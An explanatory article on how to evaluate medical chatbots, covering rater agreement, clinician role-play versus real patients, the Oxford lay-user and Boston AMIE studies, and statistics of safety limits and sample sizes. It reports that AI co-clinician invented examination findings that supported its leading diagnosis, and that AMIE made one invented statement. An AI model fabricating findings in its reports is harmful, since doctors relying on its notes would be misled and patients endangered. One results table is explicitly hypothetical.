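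Researchers could measure the effect of training by having raters score one set of conversations before training and a comparable set afterwards. Raters should not practise on conversations from the study itself, because they would remember the agreed answers and agreement would look better than it is.

### Two raters can be wrong together

Training can also teach all the raters the same mistake, which raises agreement but makes the scores less accurate. Suppose a trainer tells the raters that "Do you have any other medical problems?" counts as asking Leah, the cook with the spinal infection, about injecting drugs. Every rater will then give full marks to a chatbot that never asks about drugs.

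Raters can agree more often than chance and still usually be wrong. Buckley and colleagues' study asked physicians one question with a known answer, whether each discussion was by CaBot or a human expert, and they were right in only 16 of 62 attempts. Two such physicians judging independently would agree about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins, but about nine in ten of those agreements would be on the wrong answer.

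Consistency is even weaker evidence when it comes from a single rater. Each language model in the suicide-risk study rated the same conversations five times. The alphas across each model's own ratings ranged from 0.92 to 0.98, but the models' alphas with the clinicians' consensus were only 0.77 to 0.82.

Researchers need conversations with known faults to test whether raters recognise danger. A doctor could alter 20 transcripts so that in each the chatbot misses a red flag or gives advice that is clearly not urgent enough. Raters would then assess these mixed with 20 sound transcripts, without knowing how many are faulty. If a rater catches 16 of the 20 faulty transcripts, the detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 58% to 92%. The sound transcripts are necessary because a rater who called everything unsafe would catch all 20 faulty ones.

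Other doctors should first confirm that the planted faults are dangerous and that the remaining transcripts are sound. A rater who misses several planted faults will probably miss real ones. A perfect score is less conclusive, because real faults may be harder to spot.

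## Do results with clinicians as patients hold for real patients?

Even if raters catch every planted fault, they are judging conversations in which a clinician played the patient. A real patient may describe the illness differently and respond differently to the advice. The table compares a clinician playing Leah, the cook with the spinal infection, to a real patient in her position.

| A clinician playing Leah | A real patient | Likely effect on the chatbot's score |
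|---|---|---|
| Says the pain is constant and wakes her at night | Says her back is killing her and she is exhausted | Too high |
| Knows that fever matters and gives the temperature | Never took her temperature, or blames a cold | Too high |
| Admits to injecting heroin, at no personal risk | Fears the police or her employer and denies it | Too high |
| Notices when the chatbot has misunderstood, and corrects it | Assumes the chatbot knows best | Too high |
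| Holds back the fever until the chatbot asks | Mentions the shivering at once, because it scares her | Too low |

The last row comes from the script's rule on withholding the fever, which makes the case harder than it would be with a real patient who mentioned the fever at the start. The script is a good test of whether a chatbot asks about fever, but a poor way to estimate how many real patients with spinal infections the chatbot would send home.

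Fear can also make patients understate or exaggerate their symptoms. A frightened patient may play down chest pain, or may describe indigestion as agony and be sent to hospital unnecessarily.

Clinicians can also recognise bad advice, which helps them score it, but they can't show what a patient would do after reading it. A real patient like Leah might follow bad advice to rest at home, or misunderstand good advice and stay home anyway.

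### Medical training and the chatbot's answers

A little direct evidence suggests that a chatbot's answer depends on the user's training. For *Influence of medical educational background on the diagnostic quality of ChatGPT‐4 responses*, Gilardi, Ballabio and colleagues (2025) recruited 15 third-year medical students, residents and specialists. Each read five difficult published cases and summarised them for ChatGPT-4 as if talking to a colleague. An investigator then added the same request to every summary, asking for the five most likely diagnoses in order. Three experts scored each answer from 0 to 10 based on how high it ranked the correct diagnosis.

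The residents got better-ranked diagnoses than the students (odds ratio 2.33, 95% confidence interval 1.27 to 4.28). The researchers derived this ratio from a linear model of the scores, so it doesn't mean that residents were 2.33 times as likely to get the right diagnosis. Specialists did not do significantly better than students (odds ratio 1.42, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 2.61), although we would expect them to if medical knowledge explained the residents' advantage. Gilardi and colleagues suggest that residents are more used to technology, and two of the five specialists had never used an AI tool. They also noticed that successful summaries tended to be short and focused on the decisive facts.

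The interval for the residents is probably too narrow. The three experts gave almost identical scores (intraclass correlation 0.98), but the model treated their scores as independent observations. Counting each answer once would widen the interval to roughly 0.8 to 6.7, which includes 1, the value for no difference. The model also had no term for individual participants, so one gifted resident could have strongly influenced the result.

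Nobody in this pilot played a patient, and a third-year student who has passed an exam in clinical reasoning is much closer to a doctor than Leah is. The result suggests that how users select facts matters, but it can't show how much a chatbot's score would drop with the general public.

### Ten scenarios and 1,298 members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults from the general public in the UK to imagine that they were at home in one of ten scenarios. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that a sensible person might consider.

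Three groups each used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses.

Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the best action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the best action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

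The transcripts show where the correct answers got lost.

| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Much of the first drop came from missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant began by giving only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers.

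The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The second drop happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of them were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. According to Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, participants did not always notice or remember the right diagnosis when they wrote their final answers.

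A clinician playing the patient would probably have reduced the first drop by supplying the important facts. The second drop would not have appeared in a study like the one of AI co-clinician, Google's video system, because that study's scoring forms only go as far as what the system told the patient. A chatbot could get full marks for triage on those forms even if half of all patients would misunderstand its advice.

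The participants in the Oxford trial were also acting, and they worked from a tidy description written by doctors, whereas a sick person has to notice the symptoms first. On the other hand, someone with a terrible headache has more reason to read the reply carefully than a volunteer pretending to have one. The trial is good evidence that lay users miss much of what a model could tell them, but people who are ill may miss more or less.

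### Would newer models do better?

The three models in the trial are now old, and it is reasonable to expect current ones to do better, mainly at choosing an action. The old models chose the right action only 56.3% of the time even with all the facts, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. They already scored about 95% alone on naming conditions, so extra medical knowledge could hardly have helped there.

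A newer model might also reduce both drops by asking more questions and ending with one clear recommendation, but an exam score doesn't measure how a model handles a conversation. Bean and colleagues found little correlation between each model's results on matching exam questions and its results when participants used it. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

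Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the trial, said in a statement from the University of Oxford (2026) that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The trial supports this for three general-purpose models used by people without guidance. It did not test a system designed to interview patients.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

AMIE, the Google system from the typed role-play studies, is designed to do that. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried it with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025, in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. They posted a preprint in March 2026. Schaekermann (2026) announced the peer-reviewed version that October, in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

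The patients had already booked an urgent appointment in primary care. Up to five days before the appointment, they typed answers to AMIE's questions, and AMIE suggested diagnoses that they could discuss with their doctor. A physician watched every chat live on a shared screen and had instructions to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, asked to stop, or might come to harm from what AMIE wrote. After the chat, the physician corrected any mistakes before the patient left the call.

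Of 114 patients who began, 100 finished the chat and 98 also attended their appointment. The physicians never stopped a chat, but the preprint mentions three occasions when they stepped in with a remark, once because AMIE had described a past operation as still to come. The published count is higher. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports one invented statement and five conversations in which clinical information was added, and Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the total at up to six.

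AMIE obtained enough information from these patients to be useful. Its list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis, taken from the patient's records eight weeks later, in 88 of 98 cases (90%). This suggests a system that leads the interview can avoid much of the first drop in the Oxford trial. The study did not measure the second drop, because a doctor saw every patient afterwards and made the decisions.

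AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 55 of the 98 clinic cases (56%), compared with 81.7% in Vedadi and colleagues' role-play study. The use of real patients may explain part of that gap, but the studies also differed in the version of AMIE, the illnesses and how diagnoses were marked. Scripted cases always have a definite answer, whereas 52 of the 98 final diagnoses in the clinic had no test to confirm them, often because the problem was minor and went away.

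The 90% may also be somewhat too high. The panel that extracted the final diagnoses did not see AMIE's lists, but the doctors who wrote the records were sent those lists before the appointment. Doctors reported in 44 of the 60 surveys they returned that they had been able to read AMIE's material first. If a list influenced a doctor's diagnosis, the two were more likely to match, whether or not the diagnosis was correct. The same problem affects a blinded comparison in which physicians found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's lists and the doctors'.

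### Which patients the clinic study left out

The lack of safety stops is harder to interpret than the diagnoses. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether a nurse or a paper questionnaire would have caused more or fewer problems, and a rare danger could easily fail to appear in so few conversations.

The selection of patients matters even more. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care. Someone with Leah's fever and history might have gone to hospital without using AMIE, so the study could hardly test whether AMIE under-triaged emergencies, the most dangerous mistake in the role-play studies. The researchers also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, people whose main language was not English, and people without a laptop, desktop or similar device. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients, and supervisors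 noticed that older participants often needed more time because they typed slowly or took many medicines.

A strictly scripted role-play can include the emergencies and pregnancies that a cautious clinic study has to avoid. But a clinician actor would be unlikely to reproduce some of what happened in the clinic. Two patients had to leave the study because they wanted to discuss something they hadn't booked for, in one case a concern related to pregnancy and in the other mental health. A resident with a scoring form might have given AMIE a point for listing cancer as a possibility. When AMIE did so in the clinic, the patient became anxious, and a doctor later rated the conversation "somewhat harmful", as Hits Radio reports.

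Patients and physicians also rated some of the same qualities, such as how AMIE handled the patient's concerns. Both gave mostly favourable ratings, but the physicians, who read the transcripts later, tended to be more positive. Clinicians may therefore rate a chatbot's manner too highly, even when the conversation is with a real patient.

Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study can't show how safe the approach would be without such close supervision. The researchers similarly concluded that their evidence does not yet support letting the system diagnose, triage or manage patients on its own.

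### Making scripted patients vaguer

Researchers can reproduce some features of real patients without recruiting any. *PatientSim*, a program that simulates patients with a language model, varies their personality, command of the language, memory and confusion. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) points out that these traits mainly affect how patients talk and what they remember. It also varies how specifically patients describe their symptoms. If Leah were vague, she might write "my back's bad and I feel rough", and the chatbot would have to find out what she meant by "rough".

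*A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) separates building a medically valid patient from expressing that patient in conversation. Clinicians who write and play cases are well placed to build the patient. To guide how they express the patient, they could draw a card before each encounter with an instruction such as "name only the part of the body that hurts" or "answer the last question and ignore the others". Each case would need the same card in every arm.

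Vague answers invented for the cards still have to resemble those of real patients. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the simulated users did better than people, varied in different ways and predicted the human results only weakly. Real transcripts, such as those from the Boston clinic, would be a better basis for the cards. Researchers could count how many important facts patients give in their first message and how many they give only after a second question.

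### The same cases with clinicians and lay people

To measure the gap, a study could give the same 20 cases to clinicians and to people with no medical training, and have both talk to the same version of the same chatbot. Three groups would be useful:

- Clinicians follow the usual script, with its rules on what to withhold.
- Other clinicians read the case as a story in everyday language, with no rules on what to reveal.
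- Lay people read the same story.

The story version is necessary because strict rules would make lay people and clinicians behave alike, hiding the difference the study is meant to detect. All participants in the story groups write their own opening message. After the chat, everyone writes down where they would go for care and how soon.

Two clinicians who took no part in the conversations then score the transcripts without being told whether a doctor or a real patient typed the patient's messages. They may recognise a doctor by the vocabulary, and rewriting the messages to prevent this would remove part of what the study is measuring. The researchers can at least ask them to guess who typed the messages, to check how well the blinding worked. In the Boston study, evaluators who guessed whether a plan came from AMIE or a doctor were right 59% of the time.

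Here are some invented results.

| | Clinicians, usual script | Clinicians, story | Lay people, story |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decisive facts reached the chatbot | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| The chatbot's triage advice was acceptable | 70% | 80% | 65% |
| The participant's own decision was acceptable | 95% | 95% | 50% |

In this example, the chatbot does 15 points worse with lay people than with clinicians who tell the same story. The withholding rules lower the clinicians' figure to 70%, close to the lay people's 65%, so a study with the usual scripts would have got the triage figure about right, but only because two errors happen to nearly cancel out. It would not have shown that only half of the lay people would go to the right place in time, since clinicians mostly know where to go whatever the chatbot tells them.

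If five people in each group play each case, there will be 100 conversations per group and 300 in all. Fifty people per group could each play two cases, which would take each person about an hour at 30 minutes per case. If we treat the conversations as independent, the gap of 15 points would have a margin of error of about 12 points. With only one person per group for each case, the margin would be about 27 points, too wide to detect such a gap.

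Testing a second chatbot would show whether who plays the patient can change which chatbot performs better. A chatbot that questions people closely might perform almost as well with lay people as with clinicians, while one that waits for information might perform much worse. Adding the second chatbot would double the number of conversations, and the estimated difference between the two chatbots' drops in performance would still have a margin of error of about 17 points.

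## What can a small study show about safety?

A small study can easily miss a rare but dangerous fault, whoever plays the patient. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice in 5% of conversations has a 21% chance of giving none in 30 conversations. A study with no failures puts an upper limit on how often the chatbot fails, but after 30 conversations that limit is still high.

### The highest failure rate that fits a clean record

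Suppose a chatbot has the same chance *p* of failing in every conversation, and one result doesn't affect the next. It avoids failure once with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

With 30 conversations the limit is 9.5%, and with 120 it is 2.5%.

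The limit is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They credit the rule to the statistician Hanley and advise using it when there are more than 30 patients.

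The same reasoning gives the chance that a fault will show up at least once, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Conversations | Highest failure rate that fits no failures | Chance of seeing a 1% fault | Chance of seeing a 0.1% fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 18% | 2% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 26% | 3% |
| 120 | 2.5% | 70% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 conversations, or 1,500 hours of clinicians' time at half an hour each. A rate that low can still matter. Draelos and colleagues cite a figure of 43 million people in the United States who ask chatbots medical questions at least once a month. If one conversation in 1,000 were dangerous, those people would have at least 43,000 dangerous conversations a month.

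Conversations have to be counted separately for each system. The AI co-clinician study had 120 encounters, but only 30 were with AI co-clinician.

### A limit is not an estimate

A limit of 9.5% is an upper bound on the chatbot's failure rate, not its most likely value. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three is deliberately pessimistic and can mislead people who use it to compare options. For example, a new chatbot might have no failures in 30 conversations and an old one 6 in 100. Someone who compared the new chatbot's limit of 9.5% with the old one's observed rate of 6% would choose the old one only because they had compared a worst case with an estimate.

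*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative". It recommends a Bayesian calculation that combines the new results with what researchers already knew. If a very similar chatbot had failed in 2 of 100 earlier conversations, one simple version of this method would add those 100 to the 30 new conversations, none of which failed, and estimate the failure rate at 2 in 130, or 1.5%.

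This is a better estimate if the two chatbots are alike. A developer and a regulator may disagree about that, and the developer has a reason to choose favorable earlier evidence. Researchers can report both figures and the earlier evidence they used, so that readers can substitute their own.

### Two published safety results

Babylon's symptom checker gave unsafe triage advice in 3 of 100 cases, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 8.5%. The doctors' advice was unsafe in 6.9% of cases on average, with an interval of 3.4% to 10.4%. Baker and colleagues gave the interval for the doctors' average but not one for the checker. The intervals overlap a good deal, so chance could explain the checker's lower rate. Neither interval allows for disagreement about what counts as unsafe, and one GP's limits for safe advice would have raised the checker's count from 3 to 19.

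In the Boston clinic study of AMIE, the supervising physicians never had to stop a chat. For the 98 patients analyzed, the rule of three gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3% on the rate of such stops. The limit applies only to events serious enough to make a physician stop the chat, among patients like those the clinic admitted to the study.

Brodeur and colleagues describe three remarks by supervisors, two of which concerned emergencies. In one, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a dangerous condition, which the patient turned out not to have. In the other, the supervisor explained when the patient should seek emergency care. If we count both as gaps that an unsupervised patient would have faced alone, the rate is 2 in 100, with an interval from 0.2% to 7.0%.

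Brodeur and colleagues planned for 100 conversations because the clinic could manage that number and it matched earlier role-play studies. That is reasonable for a study of whether the system can work in a clinic at all, but they did not choose the number to rule out a particular failure rate, and the 3% limit is only a result of how many conversations they planned.

### Six conversations about one case

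All these calculations assume that the conversations are independent, and conversations about the same case are not. If a chatbot doesn't ask one clinician playing Leah, the cook with the spinal infection, about injecting drugs, it probably won't ask the next one either. A second conversation about Leah therefore adds less information than a conversation about a new patient.

Statisticians allow for this by calculating an *effective sample size*:

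*effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

Here *n* is the total number of conversations, *m* is the number per case, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between results for the same case. If *ρ* is 0, repeating a case adds as much information as testing a new one, but if it is 1, repeats add nothing because they all give the same result.

With 20 cases, six conversations each and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, so the 120 conversations carry about as much information as 60 independent ones. If no conversation fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 4.9%, compared with 2.5% if all 120 were independent.

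| Plan, with a correlation of 0.2 | Conversations | Effective sample size | Upper limit if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cases, 6 times each | 120 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 20 cases, 12 times each | 240 | 75 | 3.9% |
| 40 cases, 3 times each | 120 | 86 | 3.4% |
| 120 cases, once each | 120 | 120 | 2.5% |

Doubling the number of cases helps more than doubling the number of conversations, and takes no extra acting time. With 20 cases and this correlation, the effective sample size cannot exceed 100, however often the actors repeat the cases.

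If a study records no failures, researchers can't estimate how strongly failures cluster within cases. They have to assume a correlation, preferably one from an earlier study with similar cases, and show how the upper limit on the failure rate changes if that assumption is wrong. For 20 cases played six times each, the limit could be anywhere from 2.5%, if repeat plays of a case are independent, to 13.9%, if they always have the same result.

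### From chosen cases to patients

Even a perfectly measured failure rate describes only the cases in the study, and researchers choose cases for reasons other than how common they are. Shah and colleagues chose cases in which something the doctor sees or hears is critical to the diagnosis. They acknowledge that this may have favoured doctors and video systems over a text-only chatbot. The cases also did not cover the range from early to late stages of a disease. AI co-clinician earned two thirds of the red-flag points on these cases, but this does not show how often it would miss a red flag among everyone who might call it.

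To estimate a rate among patients, researchers need to weight each disease by how common it is:

*rate among patients = sum of (share of patients with each disease × failure rate for that disease)*

When Baker and colleagues reweighted their results by each disease's yearly number of new cases, a few common diseases largely determined the outcome.

Suppose a study has 100 cases, each of a different disease, and weights them by how common the diseases are. Five diseases each account for 16% of patients, and the other 95 share the remaining 20%. Missing one of the five common diseases lowers the score by 16 percentage points, compared with one point if all cases were weighted equally. The effective sample size can be calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about eight, so the 100 cases provide about as much information as eight equally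 weighted ones.

Reweighting therefore gives a more useful but much less precise estimate. Playing the common diseases several times, with a different patient each time, would make it more precise. The weights are also uncertain, because the number of new cases of a disease in the population differs from the number of people with it who will ask a chatbot about their symptoms. Someone with crushing chest pain may call an ambulance, while someone with a rash may ask the chatbot.

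### Adding more dangerous cases

A small study that copied the ordinary mix of patients would provide little evidence about emergencies. If 2% of a chatbot's users have an emergency, 100 typical conversations would include about two, with a 13% chance of including none. Even if the chatbot handled both correctly, the upper limit on its under-triage rate in emergencies would be 78%.

It makes sense to *enrich* the study by including far more dangerous cases than a clinic would see. With 60 different emergencies and 40 minor complaints, a chatbot that missed none of the emergencies would bring the limit down to 4.9%. The minor complaints are still needed to catch a chatbot that sends everyone to hospital, and they stop actors and raters from expecting an emergency every time.

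An enriched study should report its results separately for each group of cases, because a combined rate would mostly reflect the mix of cases. For example, if the chatbot under-triages 3 of the 60 emergencies and sends 4 of the 40 people with minor complaints to hospital, the study should report those as two separate rates.

| | In the study | Among users, if 2% have an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 3% of conversations | 0.1% of conversations |
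| Over-triage | 4% of conversations | 9.8% of conversations |

Over-triage and under-triage look about equally common in the study, but over-triage would be about 100 times as common among users. Under-triage could still be the worse problem, since one under-triaged heart attack can do more harm than many unnecessary trips to hospital. A health service needs to know how common each mistake is to plan for the extra visits and judge the danger.

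### When one failure is enough

Small studies are much better at showing that a failure exists than at ruling one out. A single recording can prove that a system can make a mistake, and shows what the mistake looks like and what led up to it.

For example, AI co-clinician invented examination findings, such as sounds heard through a stethoscope. In a case of pancreatitis, an inflamed pancreas, the actor pointed to the area around the navel. The system took this to mean the upper abdomen, which affected its later questions. It also inferred rebound tenderness, pain when someone presses on the belly and lets go, without asking the questions that would have confirmed it.

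Shah and colleagues attribute invented findings partly to the way language models learn to predict likely text, since descriptions of patients with pancreatitis often mention tenderness. Invented findings are dangerous because they tend to support the system's leading diagnosis. A doctor who later read "rebound tenderness" in the notes would take it as an examination finding, when it was only a guess based on the suspected disease.

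People found this fault by watching recordings of a few dozen video calls. A test that gave the system examination results in writing could not have revealed it, because the system would have had nothing to examine.

The researchers don't report how many calls had the fault, so the study can't show how common it is. They report reviewing 20 recordings of AI co-clinician. If the fault occurred in only 1% of such calls, the chance of finding it at least twice in 20 would be under 2%. Two clear examples would therefore suggest that the fault is not very rare, at least in cases chosen for their physical signs.

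A follow-up study could measure how often the system makes up findings by having actors show normal results where the suspected disease would usually produce abnormal ones. An actor with the symptoms of pancreatitis might press on the belly, let go and report no extra pain. If the system reported rebound tenderness anyway, the rater would know the finding was made up. Shah and colleagues also suggest keeping time-stamped records that link each conclusion to the video or audio it was based on, which would make such checks quicker.

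### Large differences between chatbots

A small study can also detect a large difference between two systems. AI co-clinician earned 66.7% of the red-flag points (95% confidence interval 51.7% to 80.0%) and GPT-Realtime earned 20.0% (8.3% to 31.7%), so the intervals do not overlap.

Smaller differences need many more conversations. If the true failure rates of two chatbots are *p₁* and *p₂*, the number of conversations with each that gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about:

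*n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

The 7.85 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and the 80% chance of success.

| True failure rates | Conversations needed with each chatbot |
|---|---|
| 50% and 20% | 36 |
| 13% and 5% | 197 |
| 5% and 2% | 585 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 |

Draelos and colleagues collected 222 answers from each of four chatbots, enough to detect a difference in how often the answers were unsafe. Physicians judged about 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, compared with about 13% of GPT-4o's and Llama's. With 30 answers from each chatbot, the study would probably have missed this difference. Only one physician rated the answers to each question, but that physician rated all four chatbots' answers in random order without knowing which was which, so differences in strictness between physicians could not favour one chatbot.

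Failing to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that two chatbots are equally safe. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* put the same 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis, a common infection, to five chatbots. By the formula above, a study of that size would usually detect a difference between failure rates of 5% and 22%, but would miss one between 5% and 10% about four times in five.

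### Deciding whether to start a supervised trial

A small role-play study can help researchers decide whether to try a chatbot on patients while a doctor supervises, but it can't show that the chatbot is safe to use without supervision. A supervised trial needs less evidence because the doctor can catch many mistakes before they do harm.

Role-play can also determine what a trial should leave out. Brodeur and colleagues excluded mental health complaints from the clinic study because earlier simulated studies had not validated AMIE for them. They first recruited ten patients, then paused recruitment until staff had read the transcripts and checked that the supervision worked. Ten conversations without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26%, so the patients' safety depended on the supervisors rather than on AMIE's record.

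Failures in a role-play study can show supervisors what to watch for. In a trial of AI co-clinician, the supervising doctor would need to check every examination finding against the video and ask a depressed patient about self-harm if the system didn't. If a fault is too quick or too subtle for a supervisor to catch, the developers should fix it before any patient takes part.

### When the model changes

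A safety result applies only to the chatbot version that researchers tested. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a study of advice about vitamin D deficiency in children, notes that the same chatbot name may refer to different models over time.

The model can change during a study. Meta replaced Llama 3.0 with Llama 3.1 on its public website while Draelos and colleagues were collecting answers, so 15 of their 222 Llama answers came from the older model. In the Boston study, the researchers switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because replies had become slow. They expected little loss of quality. If the two versions are equally safe, it is fair to combine their results. But 50 conversations with one version without a safety problem give an upper limit of 5.8%, almost twice the limit for the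 whole study.

An update can improve a system's average performance but make it more dangerous, as Hippocratic AI found with the second version of Polaris. Developers should therefore rerun the dangerous cases after every update and add some new ones.

### When the developer runs the study

Developers often run these studies because they have the system, the money and the engineers. The main statistical risk is selective reporting. If a developer tested five versions of a chatbot in 30 conversations each, and each version failed in 5% of conversations on average, there would be a 70% chance that at least one version had no failures in its test. A reader who saw only that result would think the chatbot was much safer than it is.

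Registering the plan in advance, as Brodeur and colleagues did on ClinicalTrials.gov, makes this harder. Outsiders also need to be able to repeat the test. Shah and colleagues declare that they all are or were employees of Alphabet, and they have not released AI co-clinician's code or the instructions they gave it, citing the danger of unmonitored medical use. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the material leaves other researchers dependent on Google's account. Google could let an independent group test the system on secret cases written by that group, without handing over the code.

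### What authors should disclose

Two reporting guidelines cover much of this. CHART, the *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies*, is for studies in which researchers question a chatbot and evaluate its replies. Its developers reviewed 137 earlier studies and found that fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date of the test or the number of prompts. DECIDE-AI, the *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022), is for the first small studies in which an AI system affects the care of real patients.

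| Topic | CHART | DECIDE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Name, version, and date of release or last update | Version, and the timing and effect of any changes during the study |
| Size of the study | How the researchers decided it | How they decided the number of patients and users |
| Safety | Harmful, biased or misleading replies | How they defined and found serious errors, and reduced the risk to patients |
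| People | Who evaluated the replies, and whether they knew which chatbot wrote them | Who used the system, and what training they had |
| Records | All prompts and replies, and the study protocol | Protocol and registration number |

CHART also asks for conflicts of interest and the funder's role in the study.

Neither DECIDE-AI nor CHART exactly fits a study with clinician actors. DECIDE-AI defines "clinical" as involving actual patients and excludes scenario-based simulations, so it suits the Boston study but not the AI co-clinician study. CHART does not cover randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time, and advises researchers reporting such studies to use it alongside the guideline for that type of study. Researchers who randomise the order of the arms could do the same.

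Vasey and colleagues warn against treating a completed guideline checklist as a sign of quality. A study can fully disclose that it tested 30 conversations and still be too small to support its claims about safety. Role-play studies should also report the number of different cases, how many times actors played each case with each system, and the upper limit on the failure rate for every serious mistake that did not occur.
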